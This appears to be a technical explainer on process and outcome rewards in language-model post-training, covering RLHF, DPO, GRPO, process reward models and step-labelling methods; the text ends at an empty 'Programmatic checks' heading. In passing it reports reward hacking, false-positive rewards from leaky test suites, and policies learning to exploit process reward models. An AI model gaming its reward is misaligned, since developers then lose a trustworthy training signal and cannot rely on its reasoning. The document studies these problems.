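# Rewarding process as well as outcome in preference optimisation and RLHF

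## How post-training rewards a language model

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model so that it follows instructions, solves problems and uses tools. Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example answers. The rest uses a signal that marks some outputs as better than others and makes the better ones more likely.

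The training signal can depend only on the final result, such as whether a sum is correct, or also on the steps that led to it. Both kinds of signal can be used with the same two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a stored set of output pairs, each with a better and a worse output. Online reinforcement learning samples new outputs from the model during training, scores them and updates the model.

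### Policies, trajectories and steps

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action given everything so far. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text already written. Sampling one token after another produces a trajectory, which is one complete attempt at the task. A trajectory sampled from the policy for training or scoring is called a rollout.

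Take a small problem. Mia has five boxes of four pencils and finds three more; how many pencils does she have? One trajectory is:

1. 5 × 4 = 20
2. 20 + 3 = 23
3. Answer: 23

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) split solutions into steps at the line breaks and treated each step as one action by the policy. This split is a convention, since the policy chose the tokens one at a time, but a line is about the smallest unit that a reader can call right or wrong.

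With tools the trajectory has a second contributor. Suppose the question is who was president of the United States when the director of *Jaws* was born, and the model has a search engine:

1. Search "director of Jaws". The result names Steven Spielberg.
2. Search "Steven Spielberg date of birth". The result gives 18 December 1946.
3. Search "US president December 1946". The result names Harry Truman.
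4. Answer: Harry Truman.

A step here is one turn, meaning the reasoning and the query that the policy writes before the search engine replies. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained search agents that work in this loop, which adds the retrieved documents to the context before the next turn. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training spreads reward over long trajectories, formally distinguishes tool use from written solutions. In a written solution the next state is the old text plus one token, whereas in tool use it also depends on an environment that the policy sees only in part.

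### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Many requests, such as those for a summary, advice or a short story, have no answer key. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its training signal from people's comparisons of outputs. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT. Its labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, each with a preferred (chosen) output and a rejected one.

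To turn pairs into scores, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Every output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number. It is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one.

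Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. The reward that the policy is trained to maximise is therefore a rough estimate of what people prefer.

The policy then trains on the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

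The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own outputs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours text that is unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The objective includes the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards outputs that score well without being good, which is the basic form of reward hacking. The penalty also preserves some variety in the outputs.

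Ouyang and colleagues maximised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of a family of policy-gradient algorithms. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reduces the whole family to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $a$ for the action taken and $s$ for the situation in which the policy took it. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size sets how large the change is. The algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate $A$, as do most proposals for rewarding steps.

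In InstructGPT, each training episode consisted of one prompt and one response, and ended once the reward model had scored the response. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs four large models at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a value model that predicts how much reward is still to come. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that preference pairs can train the policy without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

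Start from the RLHF objective above and ask which policy would maximise it for a given reward. The answer has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This holds because, for each prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are the same. In words, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted in favour of high-reward outputs. The formula is no use for direct computation, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

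$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both outputs answer the same prompt, and so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains for each output is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. That gives a loss that any standard training set-up can minimise:

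$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)]\big)$$

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio of the chosen output is +2, so that the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. Suppose the log-ratio of the rejected output is −1, or about 0.37 times. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is about 0.55. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen but is still far from zero. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is larger the more the policy misorders the pair. Here the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.43, compared with 0.5 at the start.

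The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so labelling a response "chosen" raises the probability of the whole response, including any bad steps in it. If both outputs start with the same words, those words add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel out of the margin in the DPO loss. Training then acts only on the text after the outputs diverge, which makes it possible to apply DPO to single steps.

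The loss also constrains only the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen output and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as the pair above, although training has made the chosen output less likely. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert calls this preference displacement and offers it as one possible reason online methods can do better, but notes that its practical effect is not well known.

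### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Mathematics and programming problems often have an answer key, so a program can replace the reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes how, for mathematics, the program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. For code, the program runs unit tests. The result, usually 1 or 0, is called a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert points out that RLVR uses the same policy-gradient algorithms as RLHF and differs only in the source of the reward.

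The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical reason for using programmatic checks instead of a reward model. A program could unambiguously check responses to every prompt in Mellum2's reinforcement learning data, so its developers avoided training a reward model, whose noise might obscure the signal.

Programs that check answers can also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which 8.82% of the rewarded rollouts in the run with the weaker test suite were false positives, meaning that they passed those tests but failed a stricter check. An audit confirmed that nearly half of the false positives it examined were wrong programs, while the others had explanations such as a defect in the stricter test or a timeout. A verifiable reward is much more trustworthy than a reward model on the same task, but it still measures only what the tests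 cover.

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The value model in PPO is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token although the reward normally arrives only at the last one. GRPO does away with it. The policy attempts the same prompt several times (64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's average serves as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

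$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With a reward of 1 or 0 and eight attempts at Mia's pencils, the formula gives these values:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
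| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. Some developers think this push is too strong. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation because, with a success rate of $p$, it makes the advantage of a correct rollout $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The bottom row of the table shows a different problem. When all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates. This is common on hard problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the difficult problems within sixteen tries.

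GRPO then gives the same advantage to every token of the rollout, whether or not that token affected the outcome. If two of the eight attempts are correct, every token in a correct attempt gets +1.73, including those in "5 × 4 = 20", those in "20 + 3 = 23" and those in any irrelevant remark in between. The update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. It clips this ratio to keep one batch from moving the policy too far and, as in RLHF, subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

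### DPO and online reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it is simple and takes little compute. According to Lambert's chapter on the subject, studies that control for data tend to find that it performs slightly worse than online methods. This may be partly because ordinary DPO learns from samples collected before training. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version drew all its samples from the initial model, and the other drew them from the model as it changed. They performed about equally early in training, but the version with fresh samples was clearly better later. This comparison did not test DPO itself.

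Open recipes in 2024 often used both DPO and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from the research institute Ai2, ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 conversation between two researchers who had worked on Ai2's models, Timbers says DPO disappeared from the leading recipes around the time of R1's release. Ai2's Olmo 3, from late 2025, still used DPO.

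Lambert, the other speaker, hypothesises that this is because DPO helps to repair flaws left by fine-tuning on other models' outputs, and the large laboratories, with cleaner pipelines, have fewer flaws to repair. Timbers suspects that fashion has driven some of the change. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage, which had also fallen out of favour by then, and its developers reported large gains from it. All this concerns models whose developers publish their methods, which the closed laboratories mostly do not do.

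Online reinforcement learning remains central in 2026, but several developers now use it to train separate specialist models for mathematics, code or agent work. A single final model then generates its own rollouts and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities token by token. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists as teachers in this way. The final model therefore gets a signal at every token, but that signal measures agreement with a teacher, not whether a step is sound. In practice, the specialists themselves still learn from rewards like those described above.

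### Outcome reward, process reward and credit assignment

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a trajectory, while a process reward scores an intermediate step. The distinction follows Uesato and colleagues, who counted the line that states the answer as a step too. For Mia's pencils, an outcome reward is a single 1 for "23". Process rewards would be one mark each for the multiplication, the addition and the answer. These marks might come from a person, a program or a model that scores each step, called a process reward model.

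The reward model in RLHF falls somewhere between rewarding process and rewarding outcome. Its input is the whole response, so careless reasoning may well lower the score, but it outputs a single score that does not show which line was at fault.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or a failure, and it gets harder as the output gets longer. According to Zhang, a solution to an easy word problem takes about 500 tokens, while one to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. An agent's trajectory often takes from 10 to over 100 turns and exceeds 100,000 tokens; in one software engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When the whole trajectory shares a single advantage, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

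### Lucky answers and punished steps

Suppose one rollout for the pencil problem reads "5 × 4 = 19", then "19 + 3 = 23". The two slips cancel, so the checker finds 23 and returns a 1, and GRPO makes both false lines more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this reward is accurate if the designer wanted only a correct final answer, but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

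*ContextRL* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a model answered a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model picked the right option, but it misread two south poles facing each other as a north facing a south, and so called the force attractive when it was repulsive. A checker that compares only the chosen option with the correct one would give that derivation full reward.

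Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning. They repeatedly sampled solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, kept those with correct final answers and trained the model on them without checking the reasoning. Human raters then checked solutions to 200 grade-school problems that the model had answered correctly. Averaged over raters, 19.8% of the solutions had at least one wrong step. The figure falls to 7.9% if both raters had to agree on the mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. Some of these faults were surely in the model before this training, but filtering on final answers cannot remove them.

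The opposite mistake is to punish correct steps. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives an example with the same sums, in which a rollout correctly computes 5 × 4 = 20 but then writes 20 + 3 = 24. Because the answer is wrong, the advantage is negative, and the update lowers the probability of both the correct "20" and the incorrect "24".

Failed rollouts contain a lot of sound work of this kind. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect rollouts from mathematics training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also tested whether such openings were useful, using the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On eight of the problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once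 when it restarted from the sound part of a failed attempt. This suggests that the openings help, but the comparison favours them. Each opening got 32 continuations of its own, so a problem with many usable openings had far more chances than the original 32.

The pattern is similar in tool use. If the *Jaws* agent finds Spielberg and his birth date but then answers "Franklin Roosevelt", GRPO penalises both good searches along with the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues looked at search steps that GRPO had penalised because the final answer was wrong. They counted a step as likely correct if every document it retrieved had also turned up in successful rollouts for the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, 43.97% of the penalised steps met that test, and the problem was more common in the early rounds. The measure is indirect, since a search can return useful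 documents after poor reasoning.

Outcome rewards are still useful despite both mistakes, because updates average over many rollouts. Suppose four of eight rollouts contain a certain step, and three of those four succeed, while only one of the other four does. Half the group is correct, so each advantage is +1 or −1. The step receives +1 three times and −1 once, so it is reinforced overall even though one rollout punished it unfairly. A wrong step mostly leads to wrong answers, so by the same arithmetic it is discouraged overall. The unfair punishment of good steps is therefore largely noise, which more rollouts reduce, but the extra rollouts take far more compute when each is a hundred-turn agent task.

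Averaging over many rollouts is less effective at correcting for lucky answers. An unsound route may reach the right answer about as often as a sound one, for example on a guessable multiple-choice question. A reward based only on the answer then does not favour the sound route, however many rollouts the policy draws. And when every rollout in a group fails, all receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from any correct steps they contained.

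## Where the score for a step comes from

Scoring each step separately would let training reinforce sound steps in a failed rollout and discourage faulty steps in a successful one. But steps, unlike final answers, seldom have an answer key, so developers get step scores from people who read the solution, further rollouts that start at the step, language models acting as judges, reward models trained only on outcomes, and programs. These sources differ greatly in cost and do not all measure the same thing.

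### Human labels

The most widely used set of human step labels is PRM800K, from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in May 2023). A fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. Labelers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid). PRM800K has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

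A process reward model (PRM) learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. The team therefore prioritized labeling solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. It retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM stood in for the human labelers, this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 randomly chosen ones.

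The labels used for training stop at the first incorrect step. After a mistake it is no longer clear what "correct" means. If a solution to the pencil problem begins "5 × 4 = 19", the next line "19 + 3 = 22" is a valid sum with a wrong number in it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a paper from May 2026, writes the usual training objective in a form that respects this cut-off, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the same reason for it. Let $c_t$ be the probability that the PRM assigns to step $t$ being correct. For a solution whose first error is at step $j$, training maximises

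$$\log(1-c_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log c_t$$

Suppose the rollout reads "5 × 4 = 20", "20 + 3 = 24", "Answer: 24", and the PRM gives the first line 0.9 and the second 0.3. The correct verdict is that the first error is in the second line, and the PRM assigns this a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The third line does not enter the calculation. For a solution with no errors, the objective is the sum of $\log c_t$ over all steps.

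Lightman's team tested its reward models by best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the test counts how often that solution has the right answer. The PRM's score for a whole solution was the product of its step probabilities, in other words the estimated chance that every step is correct. With 1,860 solutions per problem and 500 held-out MATH problems, the results were:

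| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | 72.4% |
| Majority vote over final answers | 69.6% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions to choose from. This result was important in 2023 because Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final accuracy on easier problems. The comparison was not quite like for like, because the ORM had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, drawn at random. To correct for this, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to supply the labels. Those trained on step labels still did better than those trained on outcome labels at every data size. Neither experiment trained a policy, so the results measure how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions.

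Human labels are expensive, and on hard problems annotators often disagree. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by language models, with reference solutions to consult. Three people read each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five gave the same verdict. Among the remaining flawed solutions to Olympiad-level problems, the first three readers had agreed in only about half the cases, compared with 96% for correct solutions to grade-school problems.

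Human labels also describe the output of one model at one time. A policy that a developer wants to train now may make different mistakes from those GPT-4 made in 2023.

### Rollout estimates

A cheaper approach is to score steps through more sampling, so that nobody has to read them. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. The method needs a problem, an answer key and a partial solution.

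The counts can become a label in two ways. A soft label is the fraction of completions that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Here is how that might go with eight completions in three invented cases:

| Last step written | Correct? | Completions that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4 = 20 | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 × 4 = 19 | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
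| A sound first step on a very hard problem | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, six completions carry the 19 forward and fail. The other two recompute the product as 20 and arrive at 23, so the hard label marks an incorrect step as correct. In the third row, the step is correct, but the completer is too weak to finish the problem, so the label marks the step as wrong.

Sampling more completions makes a hard label less likely to reject a sound step in a hard problem, but more likely to accept a wrong step from which the model occasionally recovers. If each of $N$ completions succeeds with probability $p$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$ this is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw the second effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels matched the human ones 86%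 of the time with four completions, and agreement fell as $N$ increased. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more completions, although PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about the same.

Soft labels are noisy when they are estimated from only eight samples. If a step's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about 18 percentage points, so the step can easily get a higher label than one with a 70% success rate.

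Labelling steps from completions also takes a lot of compute. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, note that labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 extra trajectories. In their measurements, collecting the data and training the PRM took 38.8 times as much compute in total as a reward model trained on outcomes. A divide-and-conquer search can reduce the compute needed. It tests the middle of the solution first, and if completions from there succeed, it looks for the first error only in the second half. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a tree search of this type to collect more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

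These labels looked at least as good as human ones in best-of-N selection, which checks only whether the chosen answer is right, but much worse in a test of the steps themselves. When choosing among a Llama model's solutions to MATH problems, Math-Shepherd's PRM outperformed one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data, and to the data coming from models like the one being tested.

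### What ProcessBench revealed about rollout labels

ProcessBench consists of the 3,400 solutions that Zheng's annotators agreed on. Twelve open models wrote them, for problems ranging from grade school (GSM8K) through MATH to Olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The task is to identify the first step with an error, or to report that there is none. A PRM does this by scoring each step and flagging the first one whose score falls below a threshold.

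The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so accepting correct solutions cannot make up for missing errors. A model that approves everything gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for an F1 of zero.

Among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators also found at least one error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Because a completion can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, a rollout label is weak evidence that the step it scores is sound, and the evidence gets weaker as problems get harder.

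A group at Alibaba that included most of the same people then compared the sources of labels directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on step labels from rollouts, from a language-model judge and from PRM800K:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
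|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, despite using less than a third of the data. The PRM trained on the team's own rollouts had the highest F1 of the four on grade-school problems (74.0), but its F1 was only about 20 on the two Olympiad-level sets.

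The order is nearly reversed in the best-of-8 column, but the differences there are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, better than all four. The test can also penalise a PRM for judging steps correctly. A good PRM marks down a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and may then select one with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs that several published PRMs had shifted towards judging answers rather than steps. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, Math-Shepherd's PRM located the error 13.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

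Rollout labels can still be useful if they are filtered. Zhang's team first tried stricter thresholds for calling a step correct, starting at more than one success in eight, and every increase made the PRM worse. This is probably because sound steps on hard problems often have low success rates, so a strict threshold mislabels many of them. Keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was did help. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that data found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. Applying the same method at a larger scale produced a seven-billion-parameter PRM with an F1 of 73.5.

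More recent work has not removed the need for step annotation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that do without it, including one that infers step labels from whether the final answer was right. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) tested a PRM trained on such pseudo-labels and reported a very low F1 on ProcessBench. Its own method did better than an ordinary supervised PRM in the same set-up, but Zhang's PRM, which used large-scale step supervision, had the best overall score.

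### Language models as judges

A language model with no special training can also be given a problem and its solution and asked which steps are wrong. It usually explains its verdict. On ProcessBench in late 2024, the best open PRM trained on automatically generated labels had an F1 of 42.1. Several general models did much better when prompted to find the first error. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, scored 87.9. Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage to the prompted model's ability to think before it gives a verdict, whereas a conventional PRM has to produce its score immediately. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

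A judge can assess more than whether a step is correct. Under the labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step is GOOD if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before and reasonable as a way forward, even if it later leads nowhere. A step that is correct but redundant, such as one that restates the question, is OK. This distinction is hard to draw from rollouts, because a redundant line barely affects the chance of success and so gets about the same label as the useful line before it.

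Judges typically accept too many flawed steps. In Zhang's comparison, the PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 95.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 22.3% of the flawed ones. A judge that reasons also needs more compute than a conventional PRM, which scores every step in one pass through the solution. The judge has to generate its critique token by token, and in reinforcement learning it must do this for every rollout.

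Generative PRMs combine the two ideas. They are language models trained to evaluate steps, and they write their verdicts as text. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), GenPRM (2025) has the model write a rationale before it labels the step, so that the output identifies the error as well as scoring the step. *PRO-Step* trains a generative PRM for question answering with a search engine, where the judge has to check both that the reasoning follows and that the retrieved passages support it.

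Such a model needs verdicts to learn from, and these can come from a judge that has no access to the answer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, proceeded as follows:

1. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 separate times, step by step, without seeing the correct answer. That comes to about a million checks.
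3. For each step, the majority verdict became the label.
4. From the 16 checks, the procedure picked one at random whose verdicts matched the majority on every step. This check became a training example.
5. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 63,000 such examples, either on the verdicts alone or on the verdicts with their rationales.

The verdict-only PRM reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, up from 63.9 when each solution was checked only once. It also slightly outperformed a version whose judge had seen the correct answer (66.4). Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biases the judge. It tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong. A lead of 1.1 points is small, but it suggests that an answer key is less useful for labelling steps than one might think.

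They also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Single checks agreed with the hand labels 76% of the time, and majority verdicts agreed 89% of the time. If errors in the 16 checks had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the judge often repeats the same mistake, which voting cannot correct, although errors in the hand labels may explain some of it.

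On this benchmark, the PRM that wrote a rationale for each verdict scored 65.7, slightly lower than the one that did not. Policies trained against these PRMs also learned to exploit them, as the section on gaming describes.

### Step scores from an outcome reward model

A step score can also come from a model that has never seen a step label. The trick is to write the outcome reward in the same form as in DPO, as a log-probability ratio between a trained language model and a reference model. Leaving out the prompt for brevity:

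$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the reward for the whole solution splits into one term per token. Summing the terms for the tokens in a step gives that step's score, called an implicit process reward.

Suppose a solution has reached "5 × 4 =", the reference model gives the token "19" a probability of 0.10, and the trained model gives it 0.02. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the token's reward is 0.05 × log(0.2), or −0.08. If the probability of "20" has risen from 0.85 to 0.95, that token's reward is +0.006.

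A sum can be split in many ways, so it is fair to ask why this split should mean anything. Let $q_t$ be the total of the terms up to token $t$. Now let the reference model complete the text from that point, and average $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all possible completions $z$. By definition, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the probability ratio for the whole text, which is the ratio for the part already written times the ratio for $z$. So

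$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

The reference probabilities cancel inside the sum, and what remains adds up to 1 because $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

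$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final reward over everything the reference model might write next. In reinforcement learning, the expected final reward after taking an action is called its Q value. *From r to Q* (2024) had already linked DPO to Q values, and Yuan and colleagues extended the result to any training loss that uses the log-ratio form. One such loss trains the reward to predict whether each solution is right or wrong, so it does not need pairs.

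This average gives more weight to completions with higher rewards. Suppose half the completions have a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0. The ordinary mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The formula gives 0.62 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.97 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the value that Yuan's team used. The result lies between the mean, which corresponds to a soft rollout label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard one. Yuan's team argues that this may avoid the errors of both kinds of label.

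The method works only if the reward is exactly a log-ratio of two language models. A reward model that outputs a single number through a separate layer cannot be split up this way. The derivation holds for any two language models, even a pair with no useful training, so it does not prove that the scores are accurate. The scores are accurate only if the learned reward predicts success well on the completions that the reference model would write, including completions of unusual or faulty openings. Training on whole solutions does not guarantee this.

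The experimental results are mixed. Yuan's team trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each. In best-of-N tests with three different solution generators, the DPO version averaged 50.4% correct, against 47.8% for the team's own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same data. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results. The saving in training is partly offset when scoring solutions, which requires running both language models, although the team found that it could often omit the reference model with little loss.

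Zhang's team tested two other PRMs built by this method, known as EurusPRM, and got much worse results. Both had an F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench and did worse than a majority vote in best-of-8 selection. They were also too strict on Omni-MATH, where they passed fewer than a quarter of the correct solutions and wrongly reported errors in the rest. Some of this may be because ProcessBench requires a cut-off between right and wrong steps, and a log-ratio has no natural one. Still, there is better evidence that implicit rewards can rank whole solutions than that they can locate a mistake.

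### Programmatic checks

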